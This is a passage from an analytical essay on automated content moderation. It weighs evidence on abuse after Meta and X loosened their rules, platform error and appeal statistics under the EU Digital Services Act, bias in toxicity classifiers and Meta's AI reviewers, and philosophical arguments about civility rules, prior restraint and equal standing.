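| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | 30,000 | 4.3 times | 31 and 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 2.5 times | 71 and 71 |
| All comments | 2.2 million | 5.6 million | 2.5 times | |

Bullying grew exactly as fast as commenting did, so its share of comments stayed the same, but the share of comments that were hateful rose by about 70%. Meta's decision to recommend more political content probably explains part of the growth in comments, and a new president and a new Congress had also given people much to argue about. The share is a better guide to whether commenters became nastier, although the number of threats matters more to a politician reading the replies.

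CCDH could collect only comments that were still on Facebook, and only Meta could count those it had deleted, so even a rising share doesn't prove that anyone's behaviour changed. Suppose people write 100 hateful comments in each period, and Meta deletes 70 in the first and 48 in the second. The number left rises from 30 to 52, an increase of about 70%. Earlier comments had also had more time to be reported and deleted. The study is therefore better evidence that weaker filtering leaves more abuse visible than that it encourages people to write more.

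The classifier's errors are a smaller problem. If about a fifth of the flagged comments were false positives in both periods, the growth would look much the same. The errors would matter more if the models made different kinds of mistakes about new political topics, or if "79% accurate" referred to all comments rather than those flagged. With abuse in about 1% of comments, errors in a fifth of all decisions would make the counts almost useless. However, the small number of flagged comments suggests that CCDH did not mean this.

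Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025" and that it couldn't address the claims without seeing the whole study. It did not discuss the list of abusive comments WIRED had sent, but many of them disappeared from Facebook hours before publication. Meta later told Christopher that it had removed content that broke its rules, which supports CCDH's view that the filters had missed clear violations.

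Both sets of figures could be right. Meta's prevalence figure covers views across Facebook, where 30,000 comments are a minute fraction of the total, whereas CCDH counted comments under the posts of a hundred well-known politicians. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, includes a summary stating that hateful comments "on Facebook" have quadrupled, but the sample is too narrow to support that claim, since hateful comments may not have increased at all under other kinds of posts.

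The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) campaigns for stricter platforms as well as doing research, and it used the study in an open letter urging Zuckerberg to act. Its interest in the result is a reason to check the study's method rather than dismiss the study. The same applies to the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which had criticised Meta's change from the start. The Jerusalem Post reported the League's finding that antisemitic harassment of Jewish members of Congress had increased nearly fivefold. ADL researchers had collected 337,763 comments from 30 members' pages between 1 January and 7 April 2025. Their data began only six days before Meta's announcement, a very short baseline. Meta called the method flawed and said that its earlier rules would have allowed all but one of the examples, according to JNS. If so, the new rules cannot explain why those comments stayed up.

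### X after Twitter's change of owner

Elon Musk loosened moderation at Twitter, now X, after buying the company in 2022. He dismissed its moderation and fact-checking teams, and the company came to rely on Community Notes, in which users add context to misleading posts. Christopher reports a later CCDH analysis of replies to ten candidates in close races before the November 2026 midterm elections. The researchers found hundreds of replies calling for violence, and found that violent threats and wishes of harm rose fivefold as the vote approached.

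These replies are evidence that X left serious threats visible, but they don't measure what Musk's takeover changed. CCDH compared periods within one election campaign, four years after the purchase. Candidates probably receive more replies of every kind as an election approaches, and ten candidates in the tightest races are likely to attract more anger than most. A fair test of the takeover would apply one classifier to similar samples from before and after October 2022. It would also have to separate the effects of Musk's decisions from the effects of changes in who used the site, since people who disliked the new owner could leave while others joined.

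Comparing X or Facebook with a platform that kept its rules would help, but such platforms are hard to find. In 2025 YouTube also encouraged its moderators to leave up some videos that might break its rules. It raised the share of offensive material they could tolerate in a video from a quarter to half. If abuse then rose equally on Facebook and YouTube, comparing the two would show no effect of loosening, even if loosening had caused both increases.

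### Where members of banned communities go

Reddit has sometimes removed an entire community, which changes who is there as well as what people can say. Russo, Styzcen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?*, studied bans on two anti-feminist communities, Braincels in 2019 and MGTOW in 2021, and looked for their members in a forum that helps people leave such movements. They used 48 communities with similar kinds of users to predict what would have happened in the forum without the bans. Activity there was 88% higher than predicted after the Braincels ban and 65% higher after the MGTOW ban, without a spike in toxicity. The researchers found little evidence of such an increase when Reddit only quarantined communities, which kept them out of feeds and search results and showed visitors a warning. Bad publicity could have led both to a ban and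 to second thoughts among members, but three violent events linked to these movements raised the forum's activity by at most 33%. Few members can have taken this route, however, since the recovery forum had 12,720 users in the data, compared with about 50,000 in Braincels and 123,000 in MGTOW. Earlier studies that Russo and colleagues review found that banned users often moved to less regulated sites, where their views might harden, and that some of their hostility later returned to mainstream platforms.

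## Wrongly removed comments and whose they are

Meta loosened its filters in January 2025, saying they had removed too many harmless posts. How much such mistakes count against filtering depends on how common they are and whether the same people keep losing their comments.

### What platforms report about their mistakes

Meta reported that in the third quarter of 2025 it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram, and that about one removal in ten was a mistake. Both figures can be true because Meta removes only a small share of what people post. The first is relevant to someone about to post a comment, and the second to someone whose comment has just been removed. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter, or some 570,000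 a day.

Insults probably account for few of them. According to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), the company acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook each quarter, but on fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement. An overall average therefore mostly reflects spam. If Facebook removed 300 million pieces of spam and 10 million insults, and was right about 92% of the spam but only half of the insults, its overall precision would still be 90.6%. Meta measures precision separately for different kinds of violation before adding up its mistakes, and the figure for bullying would be a much better guide to Dan's chances than the average.

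Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that these percentages come from people relabelling a sample of the removed items, sometimes with two reviewers per item and a third to settle disagreements. This can catch careless decisions, but not mistakes that the new reviewers share with the original one, such as failing to recognise a friendly use of a slur.

European law requires more detail. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), very large platforms must report how accurate their automated moderation is in each official language of the member states. The first reports on a common template cover the second half of 2025, and Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the overall figures:

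| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (users' content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Some of these figures are misleading. Facebook's software missed 48% of violations, but its accuracy still rounds to 100% because violations are so rare. YouTube's recall figure would mean that its software found fewer than two in every thousand violations, so YouTube probably calculated recall differently from the other platforms.

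Snapchat's three figures contradict one another if they describe the same decisions. For a given precision and recall, accuracy is lowest when the sample contains no harmless posts that the software correctly left up. In that case

accuracy = 1 / (1/precision + 1/recall − 1).

For Snapchat this minimum is about 90%, but the company reported 84%. For TikTok it is 91.7%, and the company reported 91.8%. If TikTok's figures come from a single sample, that sample contained almost no ordinary posts that the software had left alone. The platforms may have averaged results from several samples, which would explain these figures, but either way their accuracy figures are not comparable.

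Meta's European and worldwide figures also differ. Instagram's European report implies that 3% of automated removals were wrong, whereas Meta's worldwide figure for the third quarter of 2025 means that up to 13% of Instagram removals could have been wrong. The worldwide figure includes decisions by human reviewers, and the mix of violations may differ too. Meta's systems may also work better in Europe than elsewhere.

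Even a low error rate produces many mistakes on a large platform. TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, a count that included comments for the first time, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Software removed 93.8% of them without prior human review, and TikTok later confirmed 97.6% of those decisions. The remaining 2.4% come to about 2.5 million mistakes in six months. Social Media Today (2026) reports that the automated share rose to 94.1% in the first half of 2026. By then TikTok had 3,738 human moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

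### Why successful appeals are a poor guide

Appeals seem to offer a check that doesn't depend on a platform's own samples, and they suggest far more error than those samples do. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users in the EU contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal procedures in the DSA's first two years, and that platforms reversed about 30% of them. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that hears disputes under the DSA, disagreed with 52% of the nearly 600 content removals it reviewed between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

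But people who appeal are not a random sample of those whose comments a platform has removed. Someone who wrote a threat and knows it is less likely to bother than someone who quoted one in order to complain. Let e be the share of removals that are wrong, a the share of wronged authors who appeal, and b the share of other authors who do. If reviewers decide every appeal correctly, then

share of appeals that succeed = e × a / (e × a + (1 − e) × b).

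Suppose a platform removes 1,000 comments, 100 of them wrongly. Half of the people whose comments were wrongly removed appeal, and so do 5% of the rest. The platform then reverses 50 of the 95 removals appealed, or 53%, although only 10% of all its removals were wrong. A platform that was wrong about half of its removals would have nearly the same reversal rate if everyone were equally likely to appeal.

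Appeal figures can also make a platform's moderation look more accurate than it is, because people rarely appeal when they don't know their comment was hidden, and some who do know give up. Dividing reversals by all removals, rather than by appeals, gives a rough minimum for the error rate, provided that the reversals are correct. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* reports that TikTok removed 175 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million after further review. That is 4.8%, twice the error rate TikTok gave for automated decisions in the EU, though the two figures cover different content and places.

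Appeals Centre Europe overturned 17 of 40 removals for harassment and bullying, the category closest to insulting comments. It also overturned 29 of 79 decisions to leave reported content up in that category, so the same platforms were missing harassment while removing content that wasn't harassment.

### How errors fall on some groups

A filter can be accurate on average and still make far more mistakes for some people than for others. A common cause is that words used in ordinary talk by or about a group also appear in abuse of that group. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon and colleagues, 2018) examined this problem in comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, so a comment containing it was six times as likely to be toxic as the average comment. A classifier trained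 on those comments learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity and gave a high toxicity score to "I am a gay man".

The classifier can err even if every label in such a training set is correct, because the set contains too few harmless sentences that use the word. Dixon and colleagues added harmless text from Wikipedia articles that used the affected terms, which reduced the bias without making the classifier worse overall.

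The problem is harder to fix when the labels are wrong too. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used collections of labelled tweets were up to twice as likely to call tweets by African Americans offensive as tweets by others. The raters had often marked ordinary African American English as offensive, perhaps because they did not know how its speakers used certain words. When the researchers told raters which dialect a tweet was probably in, the raters were less likely to call it offensive. Adding more labels from uninformed raters would have reinforced the classifier's mistake.

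People who describe abuse can lose their posts in a similar way, since they may have to name a race or repeat a slur. *People Who Share Encounters with Racism Are Silenced Online by Humans and Machines* (Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that five widely used moderation systems, including large language models, disproportionately flagged real posts from a neighbourhood social network in which people described being targets of racism. Human users did the same. In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans who saw someone else's post of this kind removed thought less well of the community and their place in it.

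Newer systems have the same problem. *Lost in Moderation*, an audit published in 2025, sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including OpenAI's and Amazon's. The services often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged too much counterspeech and too many slurs that groups had reclaimed, and they missed hatred expressed in coded language. A language model can in principle recognize when a speaker is quoting an insult or using it affectionately, but these results are a reason to test whether it does before letting it delete comments.

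An overall error rate can hide differences between groups. Suppose a filter wrongly removes 1% of most people's acceptable comments but 3% of those by one group, which writes 5% of all comments. The overall rate is 1.1%, so the group's higher rate barely affects it. Yet someone in that group who writes ten acceptable comments a week would lose about 16 a year instead of five. If each removal counts towards a suspension, that person may also lose the account.

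### Arabic and smaller languages

The most quoted figure on language bias comes from leaked Facebook documents, and it most likely means that 77% of the Arabic posts flagged by Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content were harmless, a precision of 23%. *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close* traces the number to a document from December 2020 and describes it as the share of cases in which the algorithms wrongly flagged posts. York and McSherry, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in July 2026, say that the algorithms wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. Taken literally, that would mean Facebook deleted most harmless posts in Arabic, which is implausible.

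The same article's description of this as "worse than a coin flip" understates the software's accuracy. If one post in a thousand supported terrorism, a coin flip would be wrong about 99.9% of the posts it flagged. Facebook disputed the figure and said it had seen no evidence of such poor performance. The figure also concerns terrorism rather than insults, and the software is now six years old, so it can't be used to estimate how often Meta wrongly deletes Arabic comments today.

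There is better evidence that Facebook had a serious problem in Arabic. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) quotes another internal document: "We were incorrectly enforcing counterterrorism content in Arabic." During the Gaza war of May 2021, Instagram briefly banned the hashtag #AlAqsa, which people were using to discuss events at the mosque of that name in Jerusalem. The company apologised and said it had confused the mosque with a terrorist group.

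Languages with fewer speakers online usually have fewer labelled examples, and companies may have few employees who can check them. EFF cites a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a research and advocacy group, which found inconsistencies and bias in labelled data for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because companies had hired too few annotators who spoke the languages. An annotator who knows only standard Arabic may misread a Moroccan joke, and the classifier then learns the error.

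Poor coverage also leaves more abuse up. The Slovak group digiQ sent Appeals Centre Europe posts that attacked Roma, migrants, LGBTQ people and religious minorities, nearly all in Slovak. The centre found that 84% of those it could review broke the platform's hate speech rules. digiQ chose which posts to send, so the figure doesn't measure how much Slovak hate speech platforms miss, but it does show that clear violations stayed up. A filter could therefore remove a Roma user's complaint about a slur and leave the slur itself up.

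The DSA's accuracy figures could help expose such gaps, but so far they do little. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram reported results for all 24 official EU languages, while X covered seven, Pinterest gave no breakdown, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country. The law's list also omits Arabic and the dialects of Turkish-speaking migrants, and it does not separate varieties of one language, so a platform could comply fully without revealing anything about the kind of bias that Sap and colleagues found.

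### Meta's AI reviewers

Meta now proposes to reduce mistakes by having language models do more of the reviewing. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years, once they consistently outperformed its existing methods, and rely less on outside contractors. It said the new systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. Even with that coverage, accuracy may still vary greatly between languages.

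Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) gives early results for AI systems that stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. The systems also found more than twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and cut user reports of high-profile impersonation by 80%. None of these examples concerns insults or hate speech, where a decision more often depends on who is speaking to whom.

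According to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), by June 2026 language models had taken over half of the requests that would have gone to Meta's human reviewers, and Meta planned to raise that to 90% for certain kinds of content by the end of the year. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, describes the same plan, though the 90% refers to tasks rather than staff. The Financial Times's informants thought Meta mainly wanted to save billions of dollars to help pay for its AI investments, but Meta denied this.

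Some Meta employees think the company is introducing AI moderation too fast. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that one told the Financial Times that the models still removed or shadowbanned harmless content, and that there was too little oversight. The Guardian published further accounts from staff on 25 November 2026. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that they described "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff, and AI that struggled with nuance, particularly outside English. One tried to contact other teams about a problem and found that Meta had disbanded them. Another said that even people who knew someone at the company struggled to reach anybody who could correct a mistake.

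These employees see cases that outsiders don't, but they are also watching colleagues lose their jobs, and their statements don't show how often the AI is wrong. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) also cites the monitoring group Repro Uncensored, which recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the 2025 monthly rate. However, the group records only the cases it hears about, and it may have heard about more as it became better known. The count also covers whole accounts rather than comments, and doesn't establish that AI made the decisions.

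Meta replied that in its latest tests the AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. If that is right, replacing people with AI reduces both wrongful removals and missed violations, which changing the threshold for removal alone cannot do. But Meta didn't say how often the humans were wrong. If they made 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, the AI would make 87, so most of the mistakes would remain.

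An AI system can also make fewer mistakes than human reviewers overall but more for a minority of users. Suppose human reviewers judge 900 comments in English and 100 in other languages, and get 10% of each wrong. An AI system judging the same comments makes 20% fewer mistakes in English (72 instead of 90) but 50% more in the other languages (15 instead of 10). It makes 87 mistakes in total, 13% fewer than the humans. These numbers are invented, but Meta's claim and its employees' complaints about other languages could both be true in this way.

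Someone also has to decide which moderation decisions are correct. Meta compares its models with its most experienced reviewers, and heise online reports that it trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions on appeals. Any mistakes the models share with the reviewers would then count as correct, as with filters trained and tested on Perspective's scores. A model would also repeat these mistakes in every similar case, whereas separate reviewers would probably disagree with each other, and some would let the comment through.

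Still, the employees' complaints don't justify going back to human review alone. People wrote the biased labels in the Twitter collections, and users flagged the posts describing racism. Reviewers who have a few seconds per comment and don't know the local slang will also make many mistakes. The work can harm them too. EFF, which has criticised automated moderation for years, considers sparing reviewers this harm the primary benefit of automation, but adds that people hired to train the AI may also have to look at disturbing material.

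This benefit is greatest for graphic violence and child abuse, and smaller for Dan's remark about a bicycle chain, which a reviewer can read without much distress. A platform could therefore use software for the worst images and leave ambiguous comments to people. Meta says it will keep people for its most complex decisions, but if nine in ten review tasks go to AI, someone has to recognise which comments are complex. A model that misclassifies a comment in dialect with high confidence won't send it to a person.

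### Notice and appeal

If mistakes are unavoidable, people need a way to have them corrected. Article 17 of the DSA requires platforms to give users in the EU a statement of reasons for removals and demotions. It must include the facts behind the decision, the rule or law it is based on, any use of automated means, and how to challenge it. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform may not decide the complaint solely by automated means. Article 21 lets them take the dispute to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe.

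A statement can meet this law's formal requirements without helping the author much. In one from May 2026 (European Commission, *Statement of reason details*, 2026), TikTok gives "Misinformation" as the ground for removing an item, and its explanation opens with general reasons for banning misinformation. An author who received only that would know which rule TikTok had applied, but not which sentence had broken it.

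It can also be hard to learn whether a person was involved in a moderation decision. Platforms must send statements about their decisions to a public database, and the eight that Trujillo and colleagues studied sent 630 million in six months. Facebook and Instagram classified none of theirs as fully automated, although they described extensive automated moderation in their own reports. X marked nearly all of its statements as not automated, even though it often acted almost at once. X also reported taking 20.9 million actions on its own initiative under its terms of service, but submitted no statements for them.

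Bringing a complaint is difficult too. According to EU Reporter (2025), the European Commission preliminarily found in October 2025 that Facebook and Instagram did not let users effectively challenge moderation decisions. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to decide a dispute, and its decisions don't bind the platform. In about two thirds of its decisions on removed content, the centre ruled for the user without being able to judge the case, because the platform had not supplied the content. It also decided over 1,000 disputes that three civil society groups brought about content left up, but knew of only a handful in which the platform had complied.

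This procedure suits comments especially poorly. If YouTube wrongly removed Dan's reply to Maria and restored it two months later, the conversation would be long over. Restoration might still clear a penalty from his account, but few people would spend an evening on a complaint about one sentence. YouTube also maintains that the DSA does not cover comments, a position that worries Appeals Centre Europe. If YouTube is correct, Dan has none of these rights on its platform. People whose comments a platform has demoted are slightly better off since March 2026, when the centre began accepting disputes about demotion, but they still have to find out that it happened.

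Appeals also correct only the mistakes that people contest. If speakers of a dialect have learned to expect no help, they may stop appealing, and a model's training data, if drawn from past appeals, will then include few of the cases it gets wrong. EFF recommends that people rather than software decide appeals, and that companies regularly audit their systems for bias, especially in smaller languages and conflict zones. An audit can find mistakes that commenters never noticed by having people who know the dialect review a random sample of removed and hidden comments.

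## Civility against open expression

Suppose a town runs a discussion site with a filter that applies one rule without error: "Remove any comment that insults a person." It correctly handles banter between siblings, quoted abuse and every dialect. A cyclist tells a town official, "You closed the only safe bike lane in town, you gutless idiot. Two people have been hit since." The filter removes the comment, as the rule requires. A resident writes that, with respect, Muslims should not be allowed to speak at council meetings. The filter leaves this comment up, which is also correct under the rule, because it is politely worded and contains no name-calling.

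If these results seem wrong, the rule is at fault. Appeals, audits and better training data can reduce wrongful removals, but they would not help the cyclist. Filtering therefore restricts speech both when software removes comments by mistake and when it correctly applies a rule that prohibits them.

A more accurate filter makes fewer mistakes, but it can also remove more worthwhile speech that breaks the rule. In the earlier invented example, the filter with the lower threshold caught 8,000 of 10,000 attacks, and a perfect filter would catch them all. If one attack in ten also makes a complaint that people ought to hear, the site would lose 1,000 such complaints instead of 800. Catching every attack may justify that loss, but only if the rule is a good one.

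Gorwa and colleagues warn that even "well optimized" moderation can obscure the political nature of decisions about speech. A filter that made no errors might obscure it further, since wrongful removals often lead people to ask who wrote the rule.

### The case against a civility rule

The objections that survive the thought experiment can be put as five premises:

1. Rude speech is often lawful and political.
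2. Anger carries information that a polite version would lose.
3. A civility rule weighs most on people with grievances, and it lets polite exclusion through.
4. Filtering a comment before anyone reads it resembles prior restraint, which is censorship before publication.
5. Authors cannot contest the hiding of a comment if nobody tells them about it.

American law protects a good deal of rude speech. In *Cohen v. California* (1971), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who wore a jacket with the words "Fuck the Draft" in a courthouse. The Court reasoned that people choose words for their emotional force as well as their literal meaning, and that a government that bans particular words risks suppressing ideas too.

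That ruling limits governments, however, and a newspaper has always been free to reject a letter full of swearing. The cyclist could also delete "you gutless idiot" and keep the whole complaint, but only if the site gives them the chance. If the site deletes the comment, the news about the two accidents is lost along with the insult. When a comment both makes a point and insults someone, prompting the author to revise it therefore suppresses less speech than deleting it.

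The claim about anger is weaker. An official can learn that a voter is furious from "I am furious" as well as from "gutless idiot", though a neutral report of two accidents might not convey it. In a thread where everyone swears, one more insult adds very little information. Most people seem to think they can make their point without rudeness. In a survey of about 13,500 people in ten countries, described in the Technical University of Munich's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms* (2025), only 20% thought it was sometimes necessary to be rude on social media to get an opinion across. Some of that 20% may have been ignored when they were polite, but the survey summary doesn't show whether they were.

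The objection about grievances has a long history. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill observed that people mostly condemn invective against the prevailing opinion, but tolerate or even praise invective in its defence. In *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media*, Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues (2024) summarise a modern version of the objection, which holds that marginalised groups have used incivility to win freedom and equality, while standards of politeness suit people who are already powerful and articulate.

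A rule about tone also misses intolerant speech that isn't rude. Even a perfect civility filter would leave up posts that oppose a group without any insult or threat. When Pradel and colleagues showed people such posts, 45% chose "intolerant" as the best description and 39% chose "civil".

Yet people with grievances also receive insults. Pradel and colleagues cite Pew Research Center research which found that online harassment falls disproportionately on more vulnerable people, so a rule against insults may protect the same groups that it restrains. A platform can reduce the conflict with a narrower rule that protects private individuals from personal attacks but leaves people free to insult officials, and it can separately ban calls to exclude a group. Meta's rules on public figures already do some of this. The objection that civility rules restrain people with grievances is therefore strong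 against a general demand for politeness, but much weaker against a rule that protects private individuals from insults.

### Judging a comment before anyone reads it

Governments once required printers to obtain a licence before publishing a book. Lawyers call such controls prior restraints and tend to distrust them more than penalties after publication. Vargas Penagos (2025), in *The digital prior restraint*, gives three reasons: the speaker has to take the initiative to get the restriction lifted, publication is delayed, and the censor judges the work in the abstract, before it has had any effect.

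Vargas Penagos counts every automated check before publication as a prior restraint, whatever technology the platform uses and whether or not a law requires the check. Such checks are routine. TikTok, for example, told European regulators that automated technology reviews uploads first, to catch violations before anyone else sees them.

Holding a YouTube comment for the channel owner's review has three drawbacks. The comment may wait for weeks, which is too late for a remark about tonight's council vote to be useful. Its author has to chase the owner for a decision, and may not even realise that the comment isn't public. And nobody can yet know whether the comment would have driven anyone out of the discussion. Even a filter that applied its rule perfectly wouldn't solve this last problem, because knowing what a comment says isn't enough to predict its effect. Llansó (2020) makes the general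 point in the title of *No amount of “AI” in content moderation will solve filtering’s prior-restraint problem*.

The comparison with licensing is loose in some ways. A classifier takes a fraction of a second, an author whose post it rejects does not risk prison, and a platform is a private company. But a government can still cause a private company to filter posts. Bloch-Wehba (2020), in *Automation in Moderation*, describes laws, such as Germany's Network Enforcement Act, that make platforms take down unlawful content quickly but let them choose the method. Bloch-Wehba argues that platforms unsure what the law demands will tend to block too much, so the government causes a restriction it never ordered. Open Rights Group's *Legal Advice on Prior Restraint Provisions in the Online Safety Bill* raised a similar concern in Britain. The lawyers expected the bill to make platforms screen posts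 before upload, using processes the companies would no doubt keep secret.

But these laws cover illegal content, and most rude comments are legal. A company that filters insults is usually following its own preferences or its advertisers'. The objection is therefore weaker as a legal argument for offensive comments than for terrorist propaganda and copyright, where people have mostly made it.

Courts also disagree about how bad prior restraint is. The American Convention on Human Rights prohibits prior censorship. The European Court of Human Rights permits it under "the most careful scrutiny" and has called some automatic filtering desirable for finding clearly unlawful comments, as Vargas Penagos reports. In *Artificial Intelligence, Content Moderation, and Freedom of Expression*, Llansó, van Hoboken and colleagues (2020) accept that screening out malware, spam and child abuse material in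 advance has broad support, but warn against applying the same logic to other speech.

A platform could fall outside the definition by publishing each comment and removing it a second later, but the author would be hardly any better off, since nobody would have read it. Timing matters less than whether the author can respond before readers lose access to the comment. A prompt allows that, as does a notice followed by a quick review, but holding the comment in a queue without telling the author does not.

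### Hiding a comment in secret

When a platform hides a comment without notice, the author can't appeal or reword it. If a town's site hides every angry comment about closing a bike lane, visitors also can't tell whether residents are content with the closure or their complaints have been hidden. ChangeMyView avoids this by leaving a line in place of a deleted comment.

Platforms have a reason to hide comments without telling the people who wrote them, because a notice helps a determined abuser to try a new spelling or open a new account. A notice may also expose the person who hid the comment. If Dan were a stranger who had been pestering Maria for months, learning that she had hidden his comment might provoke him. A perfect filter would mostly remove the risk of evasion, because no change of spelling could fool it. Even with real filters, a platform can name the rule and offer an appeal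 without revealing the word or score that triggered the decision. It can also write the notice so that the decision appears to come from the site rather than from Maria.

Secrecy may also have a commercial cost. In *Toxicity Threshold*, Jimenez Duran speculates that a platform may profit by allowing some toxic content and letting users see some of it punished, because people like to see wrongdoing punished. He leaves the idea to future research. If it is right, a platform that hides insults silently loses this benefit as well as the deterrent effect of a warning.

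If the filter were perfect, the cyclist couldn't argue that it had misread the comment, but could still argue that a town's discussion site shouldn't have a rule against insulting officials. Notice would still matter, because people can have that argument only if they know what the rule removes. In 2020, EFF asked for the automated systems that platforms had adopted during the pandemic to be transparent, easy to appeal and temporary. The systems have since become permanent, which makes transparency and easy appeals more important.

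### Whether filtering leaves people freer to speak

Defenders of filtering reply that insults also suppress speech. Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2025), in *What People Want from Platforms Isn't What Musk and Zuckerberg Are Selling*, argue that unrestricted speech can undermine freedom to speak by letting some users intimidate others into silence. Mill likewise wrote that abuse by the majority deters people from expressing contrary opinions. He thought the law should not restrain invective, but that restraining this kind was therefore more important than restraining abuse of the majority.

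Whether a filter increases the total amount of speech depends on three quantities:

net change = comments from people who would otherwise have stayed silent − comments removed − comments that people no longer write for fear of removal.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the filter on the town's site removes 30 insults a day and brings back 40 comments from people the insults had driven away. If cautious users write five fewer comments a day, the site has a net gain of five comments. If they write 20 fewer, it has a net loss of ten. Even a net gain would not prove that the filter had helped open expression, since one complaint about a dangerous road may be worth more than several remarks about the weather.

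Platforms can count the comments they remove, but it is harder to measure how many comments people never write because of insults or because of moderation. The Wikipedia data suggest that insults drive some people away. However, the experiments on filtering found no clear rise in participation, and in short Facebook threads people wrote fewer comments after a deletion.

*Silence and Noise* (Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues, 2026) used 390 survey responses and 20 interviews to compare the opinions people hold with those they post. People with larger audiences who posted less often and felt less supported were less likely to express their views, and some of those who did speak adjusted their views to fit the group. These are associations, and people who rarely post may feel unsupported partly because they have posted little for others to support. Wang and colleagues also cite research in which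 nearly half of Americans censored their opinions online, and other studies in which hostile exchanges made people more reserved. In the Munich survey, 65% of people expected aggressive comments when they expressed a view on a platform.

Removals may also make people cautious. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (Zhao, Yang and Bernstein, 2025) studied this in twelve political communities on Reddit. The spiral of silence is the theory that people who believe they are in the minority keep quiet, which makes their view seem rarer and silences more people. The researchers used a language model to propose contentious topics, and members checked that these were acceptable to discuss. Participants then imagined a thread where nobody had yet expressed a view they held, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to post it.

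Participants were likely to post about half of their views when they thought most members agreed with them, but only 28% when they thought they were in the minority.

Zhao and colleagues found that people were less willing to post minority views in communities where moderators removed more posts, although they had expected people with such views to feel safer there. Where the removal rate was one standard deviation higher, willingness to post a minority view was about 0.27 points lower on a seven-point scale, while willingness to post a majority view was practically the same. For comparison, being in the minority lowered willingness by 0.66 points in a community with an average removal rate. The removal rate made no such difference to willingness to upvote a minority view, which people can do anonymously. This suggests that people with minority views were worried about how others would react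 to them.

The result is suggestive at best. It comes from 439 answers by 58 people about what they would do, and twelve communities is a very small sample for judging the effect of a community's removal rate. That rate ranged from 16% to 42% and covered posts removed for any reason, including wrong formatting. Moderators may also remove more posts where arguments are fiercer, so the arguments, rather than the removals, could be keeping people quiet. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people were more willing to join a moderated political discussion than an unmoderated one.

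Filtering offensive comments plausibly leads people who receive a lot of abuse to speak more, but nobody has shown that it increases speech across a whole platform. The claim that filtering frightens people into silence is no better established. The two effects probably fall on different people, and the net effect on speech may depend on whether users trust the moderators to remove insults rather than opinions.

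### Equal standing

A filter might be justified even if it reduced the total amount of speech. In *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that members of a society are entitled to an assurance that others will treat them as equals in daily life. A poster saying that Muslims don't belong in a town damages this assurance, because Muslims who see it learn that they can't count on equal treatment, and people who share the hatred learn that they are not alone. On this view, the poster does harm by changing what the public environment looks like, whether or not a particular reader gets upset.

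Mill's defence of free discussion weighs against removal. He argued that people who never hear their opinions challenged hold even true ones as prejudices, without understanding the reasons for them. If the site removes the resident's proposal about council meetings, other residents lose a chance to explain why everyone may speak there. Justice Louis Brandeis gave American law a similar principle in 1927, when he wrote that the remedy for harmful speech is more speech, if there is time for discussion.

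Waldron's supporters can reply that this remedy burdens the people under attack. A Muslim resident who wants to discuss parking would first have to defend their right to take part, perhaps repeatedly. Waldron was also defending laws against hate speech, and a website that removes a post does much less to its author than a criminal court can.

Waldron thinks the law should protect people from attacks on their standing, but not from offence to their feelings. By that test, the site should remove the courteous proposal to silence Muslims and leave up "gutless idiot", since an official doesn't lose equal citizenship when a voter is rude. A perfect civility filter would do the reverse. Waldron's argument is the best moral argument for removing comments, but it doesn't support the rule of politeness that toxicity scores were built to enforce.

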